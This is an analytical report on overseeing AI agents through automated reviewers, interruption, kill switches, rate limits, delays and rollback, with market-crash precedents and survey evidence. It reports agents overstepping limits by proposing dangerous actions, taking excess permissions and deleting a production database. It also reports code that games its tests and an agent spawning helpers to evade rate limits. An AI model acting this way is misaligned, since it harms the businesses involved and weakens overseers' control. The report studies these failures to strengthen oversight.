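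Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi want to apply the idea to all of a company's AI systems. Their September 2026 proposal, the Adaptive Governance Intelligence Layer (AGIL), would intercept each interaction, score its risk, enforce a decision and record it, usually within a tenth of a second. It could permit, deny, escalate or modify the interaction. The option to modify, which isn't among the outcomes in Singapore's SAFR design, would let the software remove confidential data from a message and send the rest.

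Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi say they have not built a prototype of AGIL and have no performance data. They checked the design against three past incidents by reasoning about what it would have caught, which is a much easier test than catching problems in operation. They also acknowledge that using AI to govern AI raises the problem of who oversees the governing AI, and they answer that people would set its policies, thresholds and exceptions.

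### Errors that the agent and its reviewer share

An automated reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post by a member of the public on the European Commission's Futurium website, argues that this is likely because the reviewer and the agent are often the same model with different instructions or come from the same developer. Both coding tools fit that description, since each company uses its own models to review its agent.

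In Anthropic's test, Claude had proposed all 52 dangerous actions, and the classifier, also a Claude model, still blocked about 43 of them. In another case inside the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full control of the account, and the classifier blocked it. So a reviewer can catch mistakes by a closely related model, perhaps because it has a narrower job and doesn't have to finish the task. But these are mistakes that came to light, and mistakes that both models make are the most likely to stay hidden.

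Using models from different developers should help somewhat. GitHub tested this on 219 proposed code changes. At the same cost per review, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic together found 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model arrangement found 61.3%, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The pair still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

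Adding automated reviewers can also increase errors. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested three models on 1,215 requests, 448 of which the rules prohibited. The best model wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Another wrongly refused 174. Requiring both models to approve each request would prevent at most one more wrong approval and add at least 164 wrong refusals. Automated review can also be slow. GitHub's most thorough option takes a median of 12 minutes per code change, longer than the controller spends on a payment.

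### Who answers for a wrong approval

A clerk who approves a payment puts her name on it, but when software approves one by mistake, several people may have contributed. For auto mode, Anthropic chose the balance between false alarms and misses and fixed the thresholds of three and twenty blocks. The customer's administrator can add rules and turn the mode off, and the user decides which tasks to give the agent. If the agent then deletes the wrong database, each of them can reasonably blame the others. The engineer at Gusto thinks the user remains responsible. That seems fair for someone who understands the tool and chose it, but less so for someone who never changed the default.

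The Futurium post describes a worse possibility, "liability laundering", in which every automated check issues a clean report and the company shows the reports to its regulator, but nobody has verified them. The post compares this to the credit ratings that regulators relied on before 2008. It is right that a log of a million approvals doesn't show that any of them was correct, but it offers no data on automated reviewers and goes too far in treating all human review as a ritual.

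Kazim replies that accountability moves "up the stack" to the people who design the system. This works only if the company names someone who can change the design and who sees its failures. At the bank, one manager should decide how many missed payments are acceptable, receive a report on each one discovered, and have the power to restore manual approval.

### Losing sight of ordinary work

A controller who sees only blocked payments gets even less practice with normal ones, which adds to the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Programmers have a similar problem, because a change that no person reads adds nothing to their shared understanding of the code. According to @IT, the Claude Code team regards that understanding as one of the two purposes of review.

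Checking a random sample of approved payments would keep the controller familiar with ordinary business, but it would be a poor way to measure what the software misses. In the example of a million actions, about one in 5,850 approved actions is harmful. At two minutes per action, she would need about 195 hours on average to find a harmful one.

Planted errors are a far more efficient way to test an automated reviewer than to test people. Before giving the software any power to approve payments, the bank could run 1,000 harmful test payments through it overnight, with the connection to the payment network switched off, and learn its catch rate on such cases to within about three percentage points. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recommends most customers start its automated approval of code changes in an observe-only mode. In a similar trial at the bank, staff would still decide on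 every payment, and the bank could investigate each disagreement between them and the software.

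## Interrupting, slowing and reversing actions

Some harmful actions will get past any reviewer, human or automated. The bank can still limit the damage by stopping the agent, slowing it down or undoing what it has done. All three need preparation, and none works for every action. Financial markets have relied on similar safeguards for years, and regulators have described in detail what happened when those safeguards were missing.

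### How often people interrupt agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people supervise agents in ordinary use. It draws on Claude Code sessions and on about a million tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

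That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic notes. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to do something dangerous, though some corrections may have been made for that reason. The 9% therefore mostly shows how often people steer the work. Many turns are also too short to interrupt. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who checks after a minute will usually find that the turn has ended.

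Claude also stops by itself to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. This helps when nobody is watching, but an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

Among the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 0.8% figure almost certainly wouldn't hold at the bank, because nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file, while the bank's agents send money. If it did hold, eight of the bank's 1,000 hourly actions would be irreversible, and one controller could check them all in 16 minutes. An action also counts as reversible if someone could undo it, whether or not anyone would notice in time.

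The study covers one provider's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude assigned the labels. Anthropic checked them by hand and found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Some of the calls came from tests rather than real work. Human involvement was 67% for the most complex tasks, where it might matter most, and 87% for the simplest.

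Since Claude Code's automated reviewer replaced most approval prompts in August, the agent has worked longer between interruptions. Users therefore have fewer natural moments to step in than the February study suggests.

### Stopping an agent

The bank can stop an agent in several ways. Telling the agent to stop is the weakest, because it depends on the agent complying. Ending the program that runs it is more reliable, but any helper agents it has started may keep running elsewhere. If the bank withdraws the agents' access to the payment network, none of them can make payments, even any that staff have overlooked.

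The bank needs to prepare for this in advance. It needs a current list of its agents and where they run, a way to stop an agent without going through the agent itself, and a person on duty who may use it without asking a manager. In July 2026, OpenAI took days to shut down every running version of its model because it had no quick way to find them all.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the controller halts an agent after it has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the payment, the next agent may pay again. To stop safely, the software must either finish or cancel the payment in progress and record which it did.

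Even a perfect stop button leaves someone to decide when to press it, and people can get this wrong while watching the damage happen.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, flooded the market with orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a setting meant to activate the new code activated an old function instead. The old function could no longer tell when an order was complete, so it kept trading.

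In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff could have stopped the faulty trading. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the faulty function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it updated late when trading was heavy.

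Technology staff then searched for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault, which required expertise and time, when they only needed to see that Knight was making enormous trades nobody had ordered and disconnect the system. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to do this. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alerts is such guidance, but at Knight's rate of loss, those 30 minutes would have cost about $300 million.

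Software could have stopped the trading much sooner. The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, an enforced limit would have stopped them after about a second.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also stop erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders of an unreasonable size, before they reach the market. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

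Knight had done the reviews and concluded that it complied. But in its first assessment, it mostly listed its existing controls and checked that each one worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the system that sent out the orders malfunctioned. The bank could make the same mistake if it confirmed that its stop button works but didn't calculate how much an agent could spend before anyone pressed it.

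### Slowing an agent down

A *rate limit* caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given period. It gives people more time because it limits the damage an agent can do before they react. The most the bank can lose before a stop is

payments per minute × minutes until the stop × largest payment

If a faulty agent sent 60 payments a minute of up to $10,000 each, a controller who took five minutes to stop it could face a loss of up to $3 million. Limiting the agent to one payment a minute would reduce the maximum loss to $50,000, even if she still took five minutes. The bank's agents normally take about twenty actions an hour each, so the limit would rarely delay legitimate work.

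The bank should count payments at a gateway outside the agents and limit the agents' combined total as well as each agent's own, because an agent could otherwise get around its limit by starting helper agents. It should also set the limit as a fixed number, because letting a program's speed depend on how active others are can be dangerous, as the flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed.

That afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report on what followed. The fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it could sell faster as others traded faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, by which time the buy orders waiting in that market had fallen to less than 1% of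 their level at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08. The pause applied only to that contract, so it didn't protect everyone. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

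The fund could presumably have switched off its algorithm, but the program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange's five-second pause therefore helped even though the program that had started the trouble was still running. The pause was automatic, and a person could not have worked out what was wrong in that time. Other trading programs probably had long enough to place new orders.

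Some trading halts are long enough for people to use. In June 2010, the SEC approved rules requiring exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The halt applied across all US markets, so traders couldn't move to another exchange. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in May but might be too short after major news.

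Rate limits do not stop a single disastrous action. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with one request. Rate limits can also do harm in an emergency, such as by slowing a security agent that is trying to disconnect a hundred infected computers.

### Undoing what an agent did

How an action can be undone depends on how far it has got. The bank can cancel a payment that hasn't left yet. If an agent has damaged a database, the bank can restore an earlier copy, which is rollback in the strict sense. Once the money has gone, the bank may only be able to compensate for the payment, perhaps by asking the supplier for a refund. Knight was in this last position, and lost $460 million getting out of its unwanted trades.

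Rollback requires a backup that the agent can't delete, which PocketOS lacked. It also requires a way to keep the changes other people have made since the backup. If an agent corrupts the supplier records at nine and staff make 200 correct changes by noon, restoring a backup from just before nine erases all 200.

The bank also has to know what to undo. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks imagines an agent that repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes along the way, which the logs don't flag. A person reads the logs in the morning and assumes all is well. If the repair later caused trouble and someone reversed it, the other three changes would remain.

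### Which market safeguards need a person

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms that use algorithms to have a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's orders that haven't yet led to a trade. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one program without shutting down the rest. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill function or be in contact with someone who does. Every year, the firm must test its systems and controls, including the kill function, with twice the highest volume of messages from the past six months.

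The kill function can't reverse a completed trade, but trading venues have some power to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers cancelling or revoking transactions when a venue's own trading system or volatility controls malfunction.

| Safeguard | Who or what triggers it | Does it give people time? | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits before a trade (Rule 15c3-5) | Software, when an order exceeds a limit | It doesn't need to, because the order never goes out | Catch bad orders within the limits |
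| Five-second pause | The exchange's software | Too little to investigate | Stop the program at fault |
| Five-minute halt in one share | A 10% price move within five minutes | Yes | Reverse earlier trades |
| Kill function | A person at the firm | No | Reverse completed trades |
| Cancelling completed trades | The trading venue | Yes, since it works afterwards | Reverse what others did in response |

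A kill function speeds up only the last step, after someone has noticed the problem and decided to act. At Knight, it would have helped only once the staff had stopped looking for the fault. The limits and the short pause apply in the first seconds, when no person could respond. The same European rules therefore require firms to set limits on the price, value and number of orders before they start using an algorithm.

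### What carries over to AI agents

Markets have advantages that most owners of AI agents lack. An exchange can pause all trading in a contract like the one in the flash crash because every trade in that contract goes through the exchange. Orders have a standard form, so software can check their price and quantity against limits. Exchanges also have procedures for cancelling some trades that should not have happened.

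If the bank's agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, the email doesn't pass through any exchange that could pause it. Software can't catch the harm by checking a simple limit, because the harm depends on what the email says. Once the competitor has read the prices, nobody can undo the disclosure. If the agent changes a record in another company's system, that company decides whether the change can be reversed. The man in Melbourne, for example, had no way to restore a stranger's place in a gym class after his assistant cancelled it.

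The bank can recreate part of what an exchange provides by routing all its agents' actions through one gateway. It can then pause all the agents at once, enforce limits on them and identify which one took an action. It can also compare what comes in with what goes out, a check the SEC noted was missing at Knight. If forty invoices arrive and the agents try to make a forty-first payment, the gateway can block it without any information about how the agents reason.

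Limits on an agent's actions work best for payments, which have an amount and a recipient, and fairly well for deletions, which software can count. They work worst for messages, because a limit on the number of recipients would stop an agent from emailing every customer but not from telling one person something confidential.

### Delaying the last step or working on a copy

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that stop buttons and rollback will work for agents, since an automatic stop needs triggers set in advance and rollback needs a safe state to return to. They add that agents may start other agents and work faster than people can follow, and that nobody fully understands how agents reach decisions. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models lists loss of control as a systemic risk but doesn't discuss emergency stops for the models.

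A trigger doesn't have to describe the fault, so it can work even though, as they rightly say, nobody can list every fault in advance. Knight's $2 million limit would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, had it been connected. The bank can similarly stop an agent that has spent too much or deleted too many records, even in a situation nobody foresaw. Their objection is much stronger for harm that doesn't show up in a count, such as the email to the competitor.

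One answer is to delay when an action takes effect. The agent finishes its work, but the gateway waits before carrying out the last step. The bank might hold emails for 15 minutes and payments until five o'clock. During the delay, anyone with the authority can cancel the action for any reason, so nobody has to predict the reason beforehand. A cancelled action doesn't need to be rolled back, because it hasn't taken effect. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works this way.

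A delay is a veto window, so the action goes ahead if nobody objects. It doesn't need a reviewer for every action, but it has to last longer than it takes for the alarm to sound and the controller to respond.

The delay also slows any task in which each step depends on the one before. An agent that sends ten emails in a negotiation, each held for 15 minutes, needs two and a half hours longer. The gateway must report a held action to the agent as pending, or the agent may treat the action as failed and try again.

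The other answer is to let the agent work on a copy. If the bank wants an agent to tidy up its supplier records, the agent can change a duplicate of the database while the original stays in use. Software then lists every difference between the two, and a person or an automated check decides which changes to accept. This deals with the doubt about rollback, because the untouched original is the safe state. In Nispel's example, comparing an edited copy of the network's settings with the original would also have exposed the three extra changes, since the comparison doesn't depend on what the agent logged.

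Staff may change the original while the agent is working, so the software has to detect conflicts before it combines the two versions. A long list of differences can tire a reviewer as much as a long series of prompts. The copy also has to be isolated, because an agent that can still send email from inside it can contact a real supplier. Anthropic describes a sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

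Some actions can't wait for review, and a copy doesn't help with them. When a security agent finds an infected computer, a bank can let it act immediately but allow only steps that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting the computer rather than wiping it. The only protection against a disclosure is to check the message before it goes out.

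## Why working review lags behind written frameworks

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, who proposed the AGIL system, say that companies have invested heavily in AI policies and built almost nothing to enforce them. Many other people who write about agents make the same claim, but the survey figures they cite are weaker than they look, and some suggest that companies lack written policies too.

### Tracing the survey figures

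Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report that only 38% of organisations monitor their AI traffic from end to end, including prompts, tool calls and outputs. They also say organisations express 82% confidence in governing their agents but actively monitor only 47.1% of them. Both claims appear to come from surveys other than the ones Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi credit the 38% to a March 2026 survey by the consulting firm EY and a group called the AIUC-1 Consortium. But Digital Commerce 360 (2025) had already published the figure in December 2025 and credited it to Akto, a company that sells security software for AI agents. Akto gives the 38% in almost the same words, along with the 17% of organisations that monitor traffic between agents, a figure they also attribute to EY. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) covers just over 100 security leaders.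 Even if Akto had chosen them at random, the 38% would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points either way.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi credit the 82% and the 47.1% to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Token Security. The figures more likely come from a report by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. According to Claw Times, 82% of executives in Gravitee's survey believed that their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions. It is unclear whether 47.1% is the share of agents that are monitored or the share that are not. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use it both ways, and Open Source For You's *1.5 Million AI Agents At Risk* reports that 47% of agents are neither monitored nor secured. About half of the agents are unmonitored on either reading, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

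More importantly, the two numbers measure different things. The 82% is the share of executives who trust their policies, while the 47% is a share of agents. An executive could be right to feel safe if the unmonitored agents can only read public documents.

The survey that Token Security did pay for also includes an 82% figure, which may explain the confusion. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 82% of organisations have unknown AI agents in their systems. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) adds that 68% of the 418 respondents claimed strong visibility into their agents. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least half claimed strong visibility but had discovered agents they didn't know about. That looks like overconfidence, although a company that searches carefully will also find more unknown agents than one that never looks.

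Other vendors report similar results. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 security executives, of whom 47% were confident they could identify all their AI agents. Schwake (2026) reports in *The Era of Agentic Security is Here*, written for Salt Security, that 48.9% of organisations can't see the traffic between their machines at all. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit if readers find the results alarming.

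In a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring tools, nearly a third of organisations said they couldn't disable or roll back a harmful agent within minutes, and 14% said they couldn't do it at all. But these answers are guesses about an emergency and may be too optimistic, as Knight Capital's staff might have been if asked the day before their system failed.

### Whether companies have the policies

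Written governance looks weak in the surveys as well. According to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, IBM's 2026 report on data breaches found that 68% of breached organisations had no AI governance policy. Use fell for five of the six governance controls that IBM measured in both 2025 and 2026. The share of organisations that required IT department approval before deploying AI tools also fell, from 45% to 38%.

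The 68% figure calls for some caution. It covers organisations that suffered a breach, which may be worse governed than others, and it comes from a paper that seems to have credited two other surveys to the wrong sponsors. But a second survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, with the company Oasis, had a similar result, finding that 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, the accounts that agents use to log in to other systems.

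Akto reports that 79% lack a governance policy for agents' permissions and monitoring, which would make written policies rarer in its survey than end-to-end monitoring. However, it also reports that 21% have a complete inventory of their agents. Since the two figures add up to 100%, both may come from the same question, in which case the 79% doesn't measure policies.

| Survey | Seller of related products? | Written rules | Controls in operation |
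|---|---|---|---|
| Akto | Yes | 79% lack a policy for agents (possibly a figure about inventories) | 38% monitor end to end; 41% have runtime guardrails |
| Gravitee | Yes | 82% of executives trust their policies | About half of agents monitored |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | Yes | – | 68% claim strong visibility; 82% found unknown agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Oasis | Yes | 78% lack an adopted policy for AI identities | – |
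| IBM, breached organisations | Yes | 68% have no AI governance policy | 92% of those with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls |
| Monte Carlo | Yes | – | Nearly a third can't disable or roll back a harmful agent within minutes |

The executives in Gravitee's survey can hardly trust policies they don't have, so "policy" must mean different things in different surveys. The executives may be thinking of general security policies written before their companies had any agents.

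Working review does lag behind published frameworks. A bank can download Singapore's advice or NIST's framework for free, but would find much less help building a working approval gate. The surveys don't show that companies' controls lag behind their own policies, because many companies seem to lack both.

Monitoring also differs from review, because a company can record every tool call without anyone reading the record. None of these surveys measured how many harmful actions reviewers caught. A better survey would record whether each company has a written rule about who approves agents' actions, and when it last tested whether that person would notice a bad one. If many more companies had the rule than had run the test, that would show working review lagging behind written frameworks inside companies too.

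### The argument that review can't catch up

Some writers think that no amount of effort will produce working human review of agents. Put together, their argument has three premises:

1. Agents act faster than people can judge their actions.
2. A review can prevent harm only if it comes first.
3. Slowing agents down to a human pace removes the value of using them.

A company that wants the benefit of agents must therefore let them act faster than its reviewers can check. It can either drop the review or still ask a person to approve every action, which she will do without really looking.

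Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi argue mainly from speed, and conclude that better policies and larger budgets can't solve the problem. In SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), the industry analyst Jason Bloomberg reaches a similar conclusion from a long list of failings, including overloaded reviewers, dashboards that hide what agents are doing, and approvers with no power to change anything. He considers remedies such as tighter permissions, better tools and mandatory delays. He thinks many are necessary but that even together they aren't enough, because they slow agents down or need more staff when the business wants the opposite. He is predicting what managers will choose, so a determined company might still do better.

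The conclusion follows only if the premises hold for all the actions that matter, and each of them holds for only some.

Speed alone makes human review impossible only when an action finishes in seconds and can't wait, as when a security agent disconnects an infected computer. The bank's reviewer could keep up with one agent but not with fifty. With fifty, the bank has too few reviewers, and hiring more than 33 would be very expensive but possible.

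A reviewer can also judge a plan before the agent carries it out at full speed. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans they saw. Reviewing plans doesn't help much when the agent can't list its steps in advance.

Bloomberg instead compares agents, which act in seconds, with meetings, audits and legal reviews, which take hours or months. A committee doesn't need to meet about each payment, because a spending cap it approved in January can block a payment in June within milliseconds. The committee's slowness matters when circumstances change. If a supplier commits fraud on Tuesday and the bank updates its list of approved suppliers on Friday, agents can pay the fraudster for three days. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB recounts asking a senior banker whether the limits on an agent could be updated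 as quickly as conditions change. The banker found the question hard and thought it needed more study.

Review has to come before the harm, which may occur much later than the action. If an agent changes a supplier's address by mistake, the controller can correct it at any time before someone uses the address. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of customers' agents appeared irreversible. A late review can also prevent the next mistake. The case for review before the action is strongest when the harm begins at once and lasts, as when an agent sends confidential prices to a competitor.

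### What review does to the value of an agent

An illustrative example in McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* suggests that a company can pay for a good deal of human review and still keep most of the benefit of using agents. In the example, a customer opens a bank account, five to seven agents do the work, and two to four teams of people oversee them. McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of agents' runs when a bank takes on new customers. The cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30, a saving of roughly 80%. These figures come from standard benchmarks, not from one bank's accounts.

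Reviewing every run could cancel the savings from using agents. McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer service agent. If the same share applied to an assumed total cost of $20 to open an account, and people reviewed 15% of runs, oversight would cost about $14.50 per customer. Reviewing every run would raise oversight to about $97 and the total to about $102, roughly what the bank paid before it used agents.

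This calculation is rough. The runs that people review now are probably the hard ones, so reviewing the others should take less effort. But it shows how the premise can be true of reviewing everything without being true of reviewing a selection.

Outside emergencies, the delay itself often does almost no harm. The bank uses agents for payments mainly to save labour, and it keeps that saving even if a person releases the largest payments.

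Customers also seem to accept some waiting. Bautzer reports in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* that McKinsey surveyed 46,000 retail banking customers and found that 72% of those who use AI would let an agent carry out one financial task. They would let it approve only up to $500 by itself. She also reports that most banks block outside agents from authorising transactions because of concerns about liability. Banks may also want to stop customers' agents from moving deposits into accounts that pay more interest.

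Bloomberg wants agents to assist people and never to make a decision that directly affects the business. Under that rule, the bank's agents would go back to drafting payments for a clerk to release. The bank would lose some speed but keep much of the value. Coupa's agent, for example, assembled 2,395 payments in five weeks even though it couldn't release any of them.

In their paper on British policing, Relins and Birks argue that an organisation often can't know beforehand which uses of AI are high-stakes, which is a problem for any plan to review only the important actions. A summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. Many small uses can also shape what a police force believes, even if none of them seems important enough to check.

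The bank has the same difficulty with its supplier records. Changing an account number moves no money, but if the new number is wrong, the controller who checks the next payment sees that it matches the record. Requiring approval for such changes solves this case, but someone first has to notice that they affect later payments. Relins and Birks suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes. That would avoid arguments about which uses count as high-stakes, but would again leave too few reviewers.

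### When checking means doing the work again

Relins and Birks also have a stronger argument against human review, which would apply even if reviewers had unlimited time. A narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score, does a different job from the officer, who considers the score alongside information the software doesn't have. A general-purpose model that analyses a case file does the officer's own job. To find an error in the analysis, she has to know the right answer already or work it out herself, and either way the model hasn't saved her any work.

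They conclude that a police force can't have both the full productivity gain and meaningful review of the same work. A longer review window doesn't solve this, because if an analysis takes a day to do by hand and a day to check, the force saves no working time even if it has a month to decide.

The argument is strongest for omissions. Suppose a model summarises 300 pages of witness statements and leaves out the one witness who saw a different car. Nothing in the summary is false, so the officer can find the gap only by reading the statements. The argument is much weaker for mistakes she can spot in the summary or check quickly. Without redoing the analysis, she can notice that the summary dates an arrest before the crime, and she can look up a quotation in a minute.

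Many of an agent's actions are also easier to check than to carry out. Finding the cheapest reliable supplier may take a week of research, whereas comparing the account number on a payment with the one in a contract takes seconds. The bank's controller can therefore quickly check where the money goes, but she may have to repeat much of the research to check whether the agent chose the right supplier.

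Checks that take little effort can also miss problems. Relins and Birks cite 2025 work by Rein, who gave general-purpose models programming tasks that software could mark automatically. Code that passed the tests was often unfit for use. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms the account number, the amount and the date may miss that the bank didn't need the goods.

A bank could redo only a sample of its agents' work. If analysts repeated one in twenty of the agents' supplier comparisons, the bank would need about 5% of the original labour and could estimate how often the agents choose badly. But it would miss any bad choices in the comparisons the analysts didn't repeat. A bank can accept that if a poor choice loses it a little money, but a police force can't justify a wrong accusation by pointing out that the model is usually right.

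An experiment could test how widely Relins and Birks's argument applies. Researchers would give one group an analysis with planted errors to check, have another group do the same analysis from scratch, and compare how long each took. The argument would be wrong for that kind of task if the checkers found most of the errors in a tenth of the time, but would hold if they needed nearly as long or missed the errors.

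### Cost and competition

If good review is possible for many actions, something else must explain why it is missing, and money is an obvious candidate. The usual evidence is McKinsey's estimate, which is repeated by Pan in The Business Times and in ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, an article about a later McKinsey report. The estimate is narrower than these articles make it sound. It covers one type of agent, excludes fixed costs such as computing infrastructure, and comes from McKinsey's own analysis, based on an unstated number of banks.

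Even so, it shows why a manager under pressure would be tempted to cut oversight. Halving the oversight of such an agent would reduce its variable costs by 35 to 37.5%, while halving what the bank pays for *tokens*, the units of text that AI companies charge for, would save only 10 to 12.5%. McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. The later report suggests checking a sample of outputs instead of every one, as one of several measures that could together cut costs by more than half. It warns that regulated banks need to consider this carefully.

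Many companies have reason to economise. In McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?*, 93% of respondents to one survey had exceeded their AI budgets. In another survey, a fifth of respondents said operating costs had led them to limit their use of AI, so some companies respond to high costs by using fewer agents instead of reviewing them less.

Competition adds to the pressure. Monte Carlo found that companies were moving faster than their teams were ready for, but it declined to recommend slowing down because companies that pause while others release products "face their own consequences". Relins and Birks expect the pressure to grow once a public service depends on AI, because by then the service will have spent the money, changed its staffing and promised the savings.

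The cost figure also suggests that companies have not given up on review. If oversight accounts for most of an agent's running costs, somebody is paying for a lot of it. Oversight's share of costs can also fall without anyone reviewing less. Bautzer reports that token spending could reach 20% of banks' total labour costs. If the customer service agent's token bill tripled and nothing else changed, oversight would drop from about 72% of its variable costs to 50%.

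EY (2025) found that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees reported gains in revenue, cost savings and employee satisfaction. Monitoring may not have caused those gains, since successful companies can also afford more of it, and EY has an interest in the finding because it sells advice on the subject. If monitoring did cause them, cost would be a poor reason to neglect it.

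If review stayed poor even where it cost little, cost would be a weaker explanation. Testing review by planting one false invoice a week takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, so a company that has never done it probably has some other reason. Competition can't be the whole explanation either, because Relins and Birks describe much the same weakness in police forces, which don't compete for customers. But those forces have shrinking budgets, so their example is less useful for judging the role of cost.

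### Nobody authorised to stop the system

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi blame the lag on divided responsibility as well as speed. The security, legal, compliance and personnel departments each look after part of AI governance, and none of them is responsible for enforcing it. Committees can only recommend that an agent stop. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a report by the auditing firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, usually the chief information officer. They add that even that person often can't halt a system when a risk appears.

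A software supplier and its customers can also each treat the other as responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, the plaintiffs allege discrimination by age, race and disability. According to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, Workday argued that it only supplied software, while employers assumed that Workday was handling compliance.

One company may train the model, another build the agent and a third deploy it, and each knows things that the others don't. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. EU law requires providers to disclose information to address it, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider this inadequate for agents. They also warn that the EU's split of enforcement between national authorities and its own AI Office could delay intervention.

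A payments clerk at the bank might see money going to the wrong account. The IT department runs the agent, and an outside supplier built it. If the clerk has to ask IT, and IT has to ask the supplier, the payments continue while they wait for an answer. Bloomberg mentions a remedy from car manufacturing called *jidoka*, which lets any worker who spots a defect stop the production line without fear of blame.

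Monte Carlo's survey offers some evidence that it matters who is responsible for agents' failures. According to eCommerceNews Australia, 70% of respondents expected to have to rebuild their systems where engineers alone were responsible, compared with 22% where engineers and company leaders explicitly shared responsibility. Rates of unauthorised access by agents were also lower where responsibility was shared. Sharing responsibility therefore isn't necessarily harmful, and it may help if it involves someone senior enough to order a delay. However, the companies probably differed in other ways too, and expecting to rebuild a system isn't the same as failing to stop it.

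Some failures don't fit this explanation. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders investigated the alert and could apparently have ended the test, but they judged it could continue. The 14% of organisations that couldn't disable a harmful agent at all probably lack the technical means, since even the chief executive's permission wouldn't enable them to do it.

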